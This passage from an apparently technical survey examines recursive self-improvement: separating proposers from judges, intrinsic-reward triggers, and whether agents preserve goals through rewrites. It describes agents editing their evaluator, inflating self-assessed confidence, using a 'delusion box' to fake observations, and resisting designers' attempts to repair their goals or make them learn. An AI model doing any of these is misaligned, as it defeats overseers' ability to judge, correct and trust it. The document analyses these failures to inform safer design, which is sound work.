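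The guarantee depends on parts that the method assumes are correct, including the descriptions of library functions and the translation of verified programs into Python. Someone also has to write a specification that captures what matters. Banerjee and colleagues found that many programs satisfy a specification but still do very badly at the task. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that limiting an agent to rewriting itself within fixed bounds can keep it checkable but does not show that its successors are better.

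### Separating the proposer from the judge

These limits work only if the agent can't change them. A robot that could edit its capacity cap or its permitted grip force could get past that limit with one extra rewrite. *L3M* (2026) warns that an agent can also raise its score by changing the evaluator, weakening a theorem it has to prove, or adding an assumption. The argument for a protected layer is that no part the agent can change should both propose a rewrite and judge it.

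Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, make this separation part of their definition of a self-improvement procedure. The policy that decides what to change may change, but the agent must not be able to change how its rewrites are judged. In their system, a language model diagnoses failures and proposes rewrites, while fixed code checks, runs and selects them. The agent can alter its training data, parameters, harness and way of making and scheduling proposals, but not the final test tasks, the rule for releasing a new version or the record of resources used.

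*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system for improving prompts that divides the work further. One component writes changes but cannot apply them. A second can reject changes but cannot write them. A third applies a change only if it passes both the second component's review and a set of mechanical checks, so no single faulty component can push a bad change through. The second component is a language model because mechanical rules cannot tell whether a new instruction contains a general lesson or just a memorised training case.

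Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, point out that if one learned model both proposes actions and assesses their safety, the same error can affect both. Separating the roles by using two copies of that model would not make their errors independent.

### Changing the judge

A protected layer prevents the agent from improving the gate used to evaluate its rewrites. Suppose the robot's gate measures only parcels per hour, and the robot finds that customers keep returning crushed goods. The robot may have good evidence that the gate is wrong, but it cannot correct the gate. Zhou and colleagues add that people usually need to redesign a fixed improvement procedure when new tasks arrive.

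One proposal would let the agent change its everyday verifier, but only if an outside evaluator that the agent cannot read, train on or modify approves the change. The evaluator compares the systems that each version of the verifier would have kept. If a verifier judged its own replacement, it could come to satisfy its own standard without getting better at its job. The designers should also set the safety criteria for a new verifier before testing it.

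Pu and colleagues suggest a more direct comparison. The old and new judges assess the same frozen candidates, and the designers check their decisions against a protected reference. Suppose the robot proposes a gate that counts broken parcels as well as speed. The two gates assess 40 old candidates and disagree on eight. People inspect the parcels and find that the new gate was right in seven of those eight cases. If each gate were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, the new one would do at least this well about 3.5% of the time. That is some evidence for the new gate, but all 40 candidates came from a proposer that had adapted to the old one. Once the proposer gets feedback from the new gate, it may find different weaknesses.

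The agent then cannot improve the outside evaluator. Zhou and colleagues leave people to extend the evaluator as new tasks arrive, and to keep scores comparable by retesting earlier versions or keeping some tasks fixed. They also warn that even hidden tasks stop being an untouched final test once their results influence later proposals. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* keeps two held-out sets of tasks, the evaluator set and the final set, beyond the reach of the improvement procedure.

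## Letting an intrinsic reward decide when to rewrite

A gate determines whether the agent adopts a candidate, but the agent also needs a way to decide when to look for one. Testing a new learning-rate rule takes many training runs and uses up part of the risk budget. A robot would waste both by searching after every batch of parcels, but if it never searched, it may keep a bad rule for years. The designers could schedule a search at set times, such as once a month, or let the robot decide from an intrinsic reward, which might show weeks before the next scheduled search that its learning has stalled.

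### Paying for progress instead of surprise

Schmidhuber used intrinsic rewards to make agents curious. In 1990 he described an agent that earned reward in proportion to the errors of its world model, the part that predicts what the agent will observe next. He assumed that the model would improve wherever its errors were large. That assumption fails in front of a screen of white noise, where the errors stay large however long the agent watches, so an agent rewarded for errors would have no reason to look away.

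In 1991 he changed the reward to pay for improvements in the model. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives a general version. Let *C*(*p*, *h*) be the number of bits that the model *p* needs to reproduce *h*, the history of everything the agent has observed and done. The reward for a change in the model is then

*r* = *C*(old model, *h*) − *C*(new model, *h*)

Suppose the robot's model needs 10,000 bits to reproduce its log. After the robot learns that damp boxes slip, the model needs 9,400, so the robot gets a reward of 600. White noise gives no reward, because the old and new models need the same number of bits to reproduce it. A dark room soon gives none either, because there is nothing left to learn. Forgetting about damp boxes and learning about them again gives no net reward, because the robot loses 600 when it forgets. If the designers counted only the gains,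 the robot could get another 600 each time it forgot and relearned.

Schmidhuber reports experiments in which curiosity rewards sped up the collection of extrinsic reward. He also says he is ignoring the possibility that curiosity does harm. For example, curiosity could lead a warehouse robot to crush batteries because it would learn a lot about them that way.

In a 1997 version, two self-modifying programs proposed experiments to each other and bet on the results. If one accepted the other's bet, the computer ran the experiment and moved the stake from the loser to the winner. The winnings were the intrinsic reward, so a program that became more confident without learning anything would tend to lose reward.

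A curiosity reward helps an agent choose what to study, but it is a poor guide to when the learning algorithm needs replacing. In the one-parameter world from the section on proofs, a robot with a constant learning rate eventually stops improving. Its learning progress is then zero, as it would be if it had learned everything, even though a lower rate would remove most of the remaining error. To notice that a lower rate would help, the robot has to estimate how much a different rule would have learned from the same parcels.

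Deciding when to rewrite is a task for metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own learning. In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) call metacognition extrinsic when people drive it and intrinsic when the agent does. They argue from case studies that agents can improve themselves more when they take over more of it, as long as people and agents share the metacognitive functions thoughtfully. They think language-model agents already have many of the necessary abilities. They also expect more unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (raising a reward in ways its designers did not intend) as agents gain new abilities on their own, so they want oversight to develop alongside the agents.

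*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the system lacks an accurate model of how it handles inputs, makes errors and responds to changes it makes to itself. The robot would need such a model to predict how lowering its learning rate would affect it.

### An emotion potential

Ando (2025), in *Emotion-Gradient Metacognitive RSI (Part I)*, makes do with much less. In this framework, EG-MRSI, the agent summarises its condition in a vector *v* of three numbers between 0 and 1:

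- confidence, based on how concentrated its predicted probabilities are;
- predicted error, updated from the gap between its prediction and the outcome;
- novelty, based on how far its current predictions differ from earlier ones.

An "emotion potential" turns the vector into an intrinsic reward:

*f*(*v*) = exp(exp(*w*·*v*)) − 1, with *w* = (1.2, −0.8, 0.6)

Here *w*·*v* means 1.2 times the confidence, minus 0.8 times the error, plus 0.6 times the novelty. The gradient ∇*f* points in the direction in *v* along which the potential *f* rises fastest, and its length is how steeply *f* rises in that direction.

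| Confidence | Error | Novelty | *f* | Length of ∇*f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.27 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.4 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 26.7 | 143 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 423 | 4,006 |

The top row is the agent's starting point. Extrinsic reward has a weight of only 0.1 in the total, so going from the starting vector to full confidence without error adds as much to the total as 254 units of extrinsic reward would. If a delivered parcel earns 1, the robot's total reward depends far more on how it rates its own predictions than on the parcels it delivers.

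Ando adds several smaller terms. The agent gets bonuses for events such as repairing a misunderstanding or recognising its own error, and a penalty for spreading misinformation. At each step it also has a 5% chance of a bonus of 0.3 regardless of what it does, to keep it going early on. Another term, which resembles Schmidhuber's learning progress, measures how much new information about outcomes the agent extracts from each new bit of data. But Ando caps that term at 1, so learning progress makes up little of the reward once the agent is confident.

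The self-modification operator *M* then computes a new internal state from the old state, the vector and the gradient:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*h*ₜ, *v*ₜ, ∇*f*(*v*ₜ))

Ando intends *M* to cover everything from small parameter changes to rewriting modules, swapping the learning rule and rebuilding the whole architecture.

### The trigger theorem

According to the main theorem, self-improvement starts at step *t* if and only if two conditions hold:

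1. the gradient ∇*f*(*v*ₜ) is greater than zero;
2. the mutual information *I*(*h*ₜ; *y*ₜ) between the agent's internal state and the outcome is greater than a threshold Γ.

Mutual information measures how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Suppose half of all parcels slip, and predictions based on the robot's state are correct 72% of the time. The mutual information is then just over 0.10 nats.

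The gradient condition is hard to interpret because the gradient is a list of three numbers, (2.2, −1.5, 1.1) at the starting vector. The condition never holds if "greater than zero" means that all three are positive, because the weight on error is negative, but it always holds if the phrase means that the gradient's length is positive. Ando's other formulas treat the gradient as a single number, which suggests that the condition refers to the length. In that case only the information condition affects the decision to rewrite.

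The single run reported in Part I fits this reading. A toy neural network ran for 150 steps with Γ set to 0.1. It crossed the threshold at about step 18, and the operator stayed active for the remaining 130 or so steps, so the signal gave little guidance about when to rewrite.

The information condition also triggers rewrites at the wrong times. Suppose the robot has adopted a learning rate so high that its network learns nothing. Its state then carries almost no information about whether parcels will slip, so the trigger stays off and the robot keeps the bad rate, whereas a robot that already predicts well keeps rewriting itself.

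For rewrites of the learning algorithm, Ando gives a separate threshold, where ε is the gradient:

Γ_alg = Γ / (1 + ε)²

Dividing by a number above 1 makes this condition weaker, although Ando describes it as strengthened. With Γ at 0.1 and a gradient length of 2.9, the threshold for rewriting the learning algorithm is about 0.007, so the agent would need less evidence to replace its learning rule than to adjust a few parameters. Ando gives no proof, and perhaps the formula divides where it should multiply. Multiplying by (1 + ε)² would give a threshold of about 1.5. The mutual information can never be that high for a question with two possible answers, so the robot could never rewrite its learning algorithm based on slip predictions.

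### What the proofs assume

The trigger is supposed to be safe to act on because a lemma states that every self-modification raises the agent's ability by at least γε, where γ is a positive constant. The lemma assumes that a small change in the agent's state can change its ability only by a limited amount, but the proof uses this upper limit on change as a lower limit on improvement. An agent whose ability never changes satisfies the assumption and gains nothing. The framework therefore assumes the improvement that a gate is meant to check.

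Ando proves the "if" half of the theorem from this lemma and a stipulation that *M* runs whenever an improvement is provably available. For the "only if" half, Ando cites a guard in the design that blocks *M* unless the estimated information is above Γ. The theorem therefore mostly restates how Ando designed the agent, and it gives no independent reason to think that the agent runs *M* at good times.

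A later theorem states that the agent's ability either settles down or grows forever, with only a finite total of losses. Its proof relies on the same lemma. The proof also shows that a certain running total is expected not to fall, but then applies a convergence result for totals that are expected not to rise. That result doesn't apply here, since a total that never falls canKeep growing without converging, for example by going up by 1 at every step.

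The convergence argument treats extrinsic reward as noise and requires its weight to be small enough for the intrinsic reward to dominate. This is awkward for the designers, because the extrinsic reward is what ties the robot's learning to parcels. The "safety invariant" that follows is that the agent's internal quantities, such as the gradient, the reward weights and a running total of "regulatory tolls", stay within a region. Each step adds zero or more to the tolls, so the total would keep growing unless the average addition shrank towards zero. The proof assumes that the expected total has a limit. Even if the invariant held, it would not limit what the robot does in the warehouse.

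The agent also generates its own goals. It keeps a proposed goal if it expects self-modification to make it better at that goal by some minimum amount, and if an "external utility oracle" gives the goal a score of at least zero. It stores proposals that fail the improvement test and reconsiders them after later rewrites. Ando concludes that the number of goals grows without limit, assuming that the chance of a new proposal never falls below some positive level. But the proof leaves out the oracle, which could stop the set of goals from growing by rejecting every proposal. Most of the problem is building an oracle that can identify which goals are good for society, and Part I doesn't explain how to do that.

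Ando's earlier model, Noise-to-Meaning RSI, has a similar gap between theorem and interpretation. In that model, an agent feeds its own output back into its context, the text it works from. The theorem's assumption is that above a threshold, each round adds at least a fixed amount to the context. It follows immediately that the context grows forever, but this is growth in the amount of text, not in the agent's ability. In a test with a small Llama model, the context grew by about 22 tokens (short pieces of text) per round when the model sampled its words at random, and by fewer than 2 when it always chose the most likely word. The test also measures only the amount of text, so a model that produced nonsense would pass it.

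### Raising the signal without improving

An agent that learns to maximise its emotion potential could do so by sharpening its predictions, that is, moving its probabilities closer to 0 and 1 without changing which outcome it considers more likely. The robot that is right about slipping 72% of the time is well calibrated if it assigns 72% to the outcome it considers more likely. If it assigns 99% instead, its confidence, measured as the gap between the two outcomes' probabilities, rises from 0.44 to 0.98.

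| | Honest, 72% | Sharpened, 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 72% | 72% |
| Confidence | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Average error | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Potential *f* at those values, without novelty | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Estimated information | 0.10 | −0.60 |

The potential becomes five times larger although the robot predicts no better. The average error also falls, because Ando measures error as the plain difference between prediction and outcome, and rounding a 72% chance up to near certainty lowers that difference on average. Ando does call the confidence "calibrated", and checking it against the robot's actual success rate would remove most of the gain. But the two measures of confidence Ando suggests, entropy and the gap between probabilities, depend only on the predictions.

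Gradient clipping does not prevent this. The agent records the lengths of its gradients during a warm-up period, then caps them at the median plus three times their typical deviation. If the cap is 3, a gradient of length 143 shrinks to 3. Clipping limits the size of the input to *M*, but it leaves the potential at 26.7 and the gradient positive.

The guard does better because it estimates the information by comparing the predicted probabilities with the actual outcomes. This comparison penalizes the robot's confident mistakes so heavily that the estimate falls to −0.60, so the guard would stop the sharpened robot from rewriting itself. But the robot still gets the higher reward, and its ordinary learning would keep moving it towards overconfidence. The theorem's "if and only if" is also not quite right, because the sharpened robot's state still contains 0.10 units of information, which is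 enough to satisfy the theorem's conditions.

The robot could also satisfy the guard by finding something easy to predict. Suppose it switches an indicator lamp on or off at random and then predicts whether the lamp is lit. It is always right and fully confident, so the potential is 26.7. The information is 0.69, well above the threshold, and the trigger fires repeatedly even though the robot has learned nothing about parcels. This is a mild case of an agent tampering with its own inputs. Under Schmidhuber's reward, the robot would get no more reward from the lamp once it had learned how the lamp works.

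### Language models that learn from their own output

Researchers have begun to train language models on signals of this kind. Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE) gives a model a bonus based on the perplexity of its response, a measure of how surprising the text is to the model itself. CoVo bases part of the reward on how consistent the model's reasoning is. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, objects that such signals measure the model's output and not its environment. A model can be unsure what to write for reasons unrelated to what it knows about the world.

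They would call an agent curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions for what it expects to learn from them, and keeps what it learned after the conversation has left its context. An agent studying a new material, for example, would hold several hypotheses and run the experiment that best distinguishes them. EG-MRSI's error term comes closer to meeting this standard than its confidence and novelty terms, because only the error term depends on outcomes.

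A signal from the model's own output can still be useful when the model already favors the correct answer. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and each round of training on its own confidence squares the odds of the answer it prefers, so that odds of 3 to 2 become 9 to 4. Four rounds raise the correct answer's probability from 60% to 99.8%, but lower it to 0.15% if it started at 40%.

| How often the model starts out preferring the right answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
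|---|---|---|
| On 70% of questions | 54% | 70% |
| On 30% of questions | 46% | 30% |

Before training, the model gives its preferred answer 60% of the time. In the first row, training raises accuracy by 16 points without an answer key. But the model only becomes more consistent in giving the answers it already preferred, so accuracy stops rising at 70% however long training continues. In the second row, the same training makes the model less accurate. Confidence rises identically in both cases, so someone has to check a sample of answers to find out which case applies.

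The damage can also be hard to reverse. On a question where the model began with a 40% chance of answering correctly, 16 attempts would almost certainly have included a correct answer. After four rounds of training, that 40% has fallen to about 2.4%. If the designers then switched to rewarding correct answers, the model would hardly ever produce one to reward. Restoring a saved copy from before the training would work better.

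Most builders of self-improving systems don't rely on intrinsic rewards for the final decision. Of 45 systems that Tan and colleagues surveyed, 69% improve against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or a list of correct answers. They also note that a model corrects little when it revises its own answers without an external signal.

### Who approves the rewrite

An intrinsic signal can prompt the agent to look for a rewrite, and it can also approve the rewrite that the agent finds. In EG-MRSI it does both, because *M* changes the agent as soon as the trigger fires, without comparing the new version with the old one. Ando mentions an oversight classifier, with an initial rate of policy violations set at 2%, but its output is not one of the trigger's conditions. An ethics module is meant to assess structural changes, but Ando leaves its formal design, safety certificates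 and rollback guarantees to a planned Part II.

The difference matters a great deal when most candidates are bad. Suppose the signal prompts 40 rewrites and 32 of them are no improvement. An agent that lets the signal approve rewrites adopts all 32. If a separate gate passes at most 5% of such candidates, the agent adopts fewer than two of the 32 on average, however badly timed the prompts were. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists held-out evaluation, tests that old abilities still work, isolated versions and rollback as requirements for such checking.

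A badly timed prompt still wastes testing time. If the robot's trigger fired 130 times, as in the toy run, and each prompt led to a test of 8,100 pairs of parcels, the tests would take about four years at one parcel a minute. The designers could limit the number of tests a signal can start, or require the signal to stay on for some time before it starts one.

The gate must also leave the intrinsic reward out of its score. If the score were EG-MRSI's total reward, sharpening the slip predictions would add 9.8 to the score, enough to outweigh a loss of 98 units of extrinsic reward. A statistical test would confirm that gain quickly, and the certificate would be correct, but the robot would be no better at moving parcels.

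With a separate gate, the more worrying failure is a signal that never fires. This may happen when a robot is confidently wrong or has settled in front of its lamp, so I would keep the monthly timetable as well.

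## Whether the agent keeps its goal through a rewrite

A statistical gate does not check whether a successor still pursues the goal of the agent it replaces. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that the agent has its own reason to check this, and that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification.

A rewrite affects everything the agent does afterwards. It can benefit the agent for the rest of its life by speeding up learning, but if it also subtly changes the goal, it does harm for just as long, judged by the goal the agent has now. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines an arsonist persuading a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books. The agent should refuse, because after the change it would work against what it values now.

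Omohundro allows three exceptions, which all arise because an agent has to store its utility function somewhere. An odd utility function might reward the agent for storing a different one. A very long one might take up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might add a taste for revenge and show it to opponents to deter them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a very poor agent might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated one might accept a partial change to avoid destruction. In each case the agent changes its goal only because doing so serves the goal it already has.

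### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

In their model, each action makes a move in the world and installs the utility function or policy that the agent will use at the next step. A policy is the rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, which the agent discounts by a factor γ, less than 1, for every step of delay.

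Let *u*ₜ be the present utility function, π the present policy, and *u*ₜ₊₁ and πₜ₊₁ the ones that the action installs. The three kinds of agent value an action as follows:

- hedonistic: *Q* = E[ *u*ₜ₊₁ + γ*V*(π) ]
- ignorant: *Q* = E[ *u*ₜ + γ*V*(π) ]
- realistic: *Q* = E[ *u*ₜ + γ*V*(πₜ₊₁) ]

*V* is the value of all later steps, calculated by the same rule. A hedonistic agent scores each later step with the utility function it will have by then, while the other two use their present function for every step. Only the realistic agent takes into account that the policy it installs will choose its later actions.

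Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess agent that plays through a text interface. A bug lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent scores 0.6 per step at chess and can send the command along with a normal move. After the switch it would have no reason to win, and would score 0.1 per step by its original utility function. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a constant score per step adds up to ten times that score over an unlimited future.

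| Agent | Value of keeping the chess goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switch |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent expects a perfect score forever. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing as it does now, so it sees no difference and may switch by accident. The realistic agent expects one more good move and then a long run of bad ones, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. The other two would also get 1.5 when scored by the standard of chess.

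It is easy to build an agent that is ignorant of how its actions could change it, because designers often model agents as separate from their world and unaffected by anything they do. Everitt and colleagues count a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer as a case of self-modification. They consider hedonistic agents, which judge a change of goal by how well they would score under the new goal, more dangerous than ignorant ones. A hedonistic agent that has switched to a goal that gives it a perfect score might care only about surviving to enjoy that score. An EG-MRSI agent would be hedonistic if it could rewrite the weights in its emotion potential and chose rewrites for the reward the new weights would produce.

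### What the theorem requires

The main theorem concerns a realistic agent whose first policy is optimal by its initial utility function *u*₁. However the agent modifies itself, each action it takes has the same expected value, by *u*₁, as the action its first policy would have chosen.

To prove this, suppose that the current policy picks the best action according to *u*₁, and that this action installs a successor that would choose badly after some observation. Keeping the current policy would have been worth more, because it chooses well after every observation and the agent considers each observation possible. So the action was not the best, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

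The theorem has four conditions:

1. The agent foresees how each modification will change its later behaviour.
2. It judges the result by its present utility function.
3. It always picks the action with the highest expected value, given its beliefs.
4. Neither its utility nor its observations depend on the modification as such.

The fourth condition rules out the deal in LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, in which an agent receives an enormous reward for making itself unable to do anything else. A utility maximiser would accept the deal, and would have almost nothing left if it had misjudged the offer.

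Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since they maximise the quantity that measures performance. The theorem is still useful because it identifies the conditions behind Omohundro's argument. Designers also don't have to penalise self-modification, so the agent can still install faster code that behaves the same way. The Gödel machine's target theorem meets the first two conditions to the extent that its axioms are true.

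Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict gain. Under that rule, even an ignorant agent doesn't modify itself, because it values changing and staying the same equally. Everitt and colleagues dropped the rule, so their realistic agents can break ties in any way and still make only harmless changes.

Hibbard also points out that an agent can't use its own forecasts to assess whether another way of forecasting is better, because those forecasts come from the model it would replace. It has to compare the old and new models on past observations. The warehouse robot would need to do this if its new learning-rate rule changed how it predicts which parcels will slip.

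Both theorems also assume an agent that already chooses perfectly and so has nothing to gain from a better learning algorithm. But a robot considers a new learning rate because its current one is not good enough.

### Changing the evidence instead of the goal

An agent can keep its utility function and still stop doing its job if it can tamper with what it observes. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau model this with a "delusion box", a program the agent writes to alter its observations before they reach it.

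Suppose an agent that maximises reward gets 0.6 per step honestly, but may have access to a box that would let it show itself a reward of 1. If it assigns probability *P* to the box being real, using the box is worth at least *P*, and not using it is worth at most 0.6*P* + (1 − *P*). The agent will therefore use the box once *P* exceeds 1/1.4, or about 71%. An agent that aims to observe a certain goal being reached would also use it, and so would one that aims to predict its observations correctly. Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau considered, only the one that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

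They add that a Gödel machine could do the same, since a proof that the box raises its total reward would justify using it. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it covers changes to the utility function, not to the observations that go into it.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's code. In one special case, the code can only stay the same or become a "simpleton" that always acts the same way and sets the box to show no reward. The reward-maximising agent gets a reward of 1 at every step while its code is intact and 0 otherwise, so its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. Such an agent would protect its code from every bad rewrite but would not care about parcels. Ring and Orseau argue for most of these claims without fully proving them.

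Hibbard's remedy is to define utility in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. In one of his examples, the agent observes a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent earns 1 each time it guesses the next value correctly. If it watches the variable, it always guesses right on three of every four steps and half the time on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it uses the box, it can no longer see the variable and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves the box alone.

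The remedy works because the agent needs fresh observations. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would lose nothing by blinding itself. The designers must also describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, and the description may not match anything in that model. A robot can't use the goal "parcels delivered intact" if its model has nothing corresponding to "intact". Hibbard shows that the approach works in two small examples but gives no general proof.

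### Agents that are only nearly rational

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) weakened the realistic agent in four ways to test whether an almost perfect agent would almost keep its goal. They calculated the most that each agent could lose from step *t* onwards, without discounting the loss back to the start. The example figures use γ = 0.9, which makes the greatest possible value 10, and an error ε of 0.01.

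| Limitation | Greatest loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice: the agent's plan is worth up to ε less than the best one | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 0.68 at step 41, all 10 from step 67 |
| Misaligned: its utility function is wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Ignorant of the world: its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
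| Impatient: it discounts by γ when the right factor is γ* | About (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*), where γᵏ = 1/2 | 4.4 if it uses 0.8 instead of 0.9 |

(An agent that is ignorant of the world in this sense may understand self-modification perfectly well, unlike the ignorant agent of Everitt and colleagues.)

Only the first loss grows with time. The other three agents still choose perfectly by their own slightly wrong standards, so they make no modification that looks harmful by those standards. But a loss that doesn't grow can still be large. An agent that discounts too steeply may accept a worthless future in exchange for a few good steps now, and it would make the same mistake even if it could not modify itself.

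The first loss grows because discounting gives less weight to later losses. If the agent loses an amount *D* at step *t*, the loss is worth only γᵗ⁻¹*D* at step 1. The plan counts as nearly optimal if that figure is at most ε, so *D* can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

Tětek and colleagues construct a chain of policies that comes close to this limit. In the chess agent's case, each policy plays well and installs the next one, until the policy that takes over at step 67 plays as badly as possible, as do all its successors. Measured from step 1, the discounted loss is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, which is within the permitted error of 0.01. Measured from step 2, it is 0.0106, which exceeds the permitted error, but only the first policy had to meet that standard. The loss grows by about 11% with each further handover and reaches the full 10 at step 67.

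One possible safeguard is to require every successor to be within 0.01 of the best policy when judged from its own first step. The second policy in this chain would already fail that test, but applying the test would mean measuring a very small loss 65 steps in the future.

A nearly optimal agent can also fail completely in a rare situation. Suppose a successor plays perfectly unless its first observation is one that has a probability of 0.001, in which case it scores nothing for the rest of its life. The expected loss is 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, again within the limit. For the warehouse robot, the rare observation might be a damaged battery.

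A designer who really discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step has no reason to object to this deterioration, since the total discounted loss never exceeds 0.01. But designers often discount to make the calculation manageable, and they may care about step 67 as much as step 1. A γ nearer 1 slows the deterioration. With γ = 0.99, the agent could not lose everything until after step 900.

Tětek and colleagues' bounds describe the worst case for an agent that can make any modification at any time, with no people able to correct it. Their analysis also places a hard limit on the size of each error instead of treating large errors as rare. The result shows that near-perfect choice is not enough to guarantee a stable goal, but it does not estimate how quickly a typical agent would drift.

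### Preserving the wrong goal

Everitt and colleagues assume that *u*₁ captures what the designers want. If it doesn't, the theorem implies that the agent will keep the wrong goal. A robot that values only parcels per hour will keep that goal through 40 rewrites and choose each successor for being better at achieving it. The accepted updates may then lower the score the designers care about.

The agent also has a reason to resist correction. *Rational agents have universal drives* describes a chess robot that resists its designers' attempt to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Suppose such a change would halve the realistic chess agent's score from the next step on. Keeping the old goal is worth 6 and accepting the new one is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.3, so the agent would sacrifice up to 2.7 units of utility to prevent the change. If Omohundro's argument is right,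 an agent will refuse to corrupt its own goal but will also refuse to let anyone repair it.

Letting the agent learn its goal from people does not necessarily solve this problem. Suppose the robot now values only speed, but would come to value unbroken parcels after a month of customer complaints. Judged by its present utility function, learning that lesson would make it slower for no benefit. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent in this position will want to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove its tendency to explore if exploring lowers its expected utility.

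Pu and colleagues ask whether a revision keeps the authorised goals or changes them only with human authorisation. This standard fits these cases better than strict preservation. A robot that accepted a breakage penalty from its designers would pass even though its goal had changed, while one that blocked the penalty would fail.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

All of these theorems treat the utility function as a separate object that the agent can consult, copy and pass on. The robot's neural network contains no such object. Its designers wrote a reward formula, but that formula is in the training program, not in the network. The robot's behavior in the warehouse depends on parameters that training adjusted to increase reward.

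Copying the reward formula into a successor doesn't guarantee that the goal survives. Two robots might train on the same formula, one with the old learning-rate rule and one with the new, and earn equal rewards on every parcel in the training data. If the fragile parcels in that data all came in brown boxes, one robot may have learned to hold fragile things gently and the other to hold brown boxes gently. They will behave differently when a fragile parcel arrives in a white box, but comparing their reward formulas won't reveal the difference. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) gives this gap between competent behaviour and correct goals as a reason to limit which goals an agent may adopt for itself.

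Omohundro said that designers might at first leave a system's goals "buried, encoded in an algorithm", but he expected a capable system to make them explicit so that its later versions would preserve them. A language model can write down a goal, but the description may not match what determines its behaviour. If it doesn't, a successor that follows the description will have a different goal from the original model.

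The theorem's conditions are hard to check when an agent has no readable utility function. Such an agent may still judge rewrites consistently, but its designers can't confirm this by inspecting its code. Pu and colleagues consider it an open question how far such requirements persist when a language model revises its own improvement procedure many times. They cite one study that measured shifts in alignment over a limited series of updates.

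### Metagoals for slow change

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, assumes that a capable agent's goals will change. He proposes giving the agent a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change. One kind of metagoal is meant to make those goals eventually settle, and another lets them keep changing at a moderate pace.

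Let *G*(*t*) be the agent's goals at time *t*, and let *d* measure the distance between two sets of goals. The simplest metagoal tells the agent to make each change smaller than the last:

*d*(*G*(*t* + *N*), *G*(*t*)) < *c* × *d*(*G*(*t*), *G*(*t* − *N*)), with *c* < 1

Suppose the robot's goal gives a weight of 0.6 to care and 0.4 to speed, and its first rewrite moves the weight on care by 0.1. If *c* is 0.5, the later changes are smaller than 0.05, 0.025 and so on, so the total change stays below 0.2. If *c* is 0.9, the limit on the total change is 1, which is enough for care to disappear. The metagoal limits how fast the goal moves, but whether the robot remains careful depends on the size and direction of the first change and on *c*.

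Random events will also keep disturbing the goal. Goertzel expects the changes to settle at some small size instead of vanishing, like the swings of a damped pendulum that is nudged repeatedly. But the rule compares each change only with the one before it and does not pull the goal back to where it started. If 400 independent changes each moved the weight by 0.01 in a random direction, they would typically add up to a shift of about 0.2.

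The mathematical support comes from the contraction mapping theorem. Let *F* map the probability distribution over the agent's possible states, including its goals, to the distribution one interval later. If *F* shrinks the distance between any two distributions by at least a fixed factor, applying it repeatedly leads from every starting distribution to the same equilibrium. Goertzel argues informally that the metagoal makes *F* behave like this on average.

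This argument has a gap because the theorem requires two different agents to become more alike, whereas the metagoal makes one agent's successive changes smaller. A careful robot and a reckless one could each make smaller and smaller changes and settle near their own original goals. If the theorem did apply, both would end up with the same distribution of goals. That distribution would be stable, but it would not preserve the original goals, so the designers' choice of a careful goal would make no difference in the long run.

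Goertzel describes his treatment as semi-formal and lists seven ways its assumptions could fail. For example, the agent may spend too little effort on the metagoal, rare events may cause large jumps, or the agent may gradually find ways around the metagoal as it modifies other parts of itself. He is looking for a strong bias towards stable goals and does not expect a guarantee.

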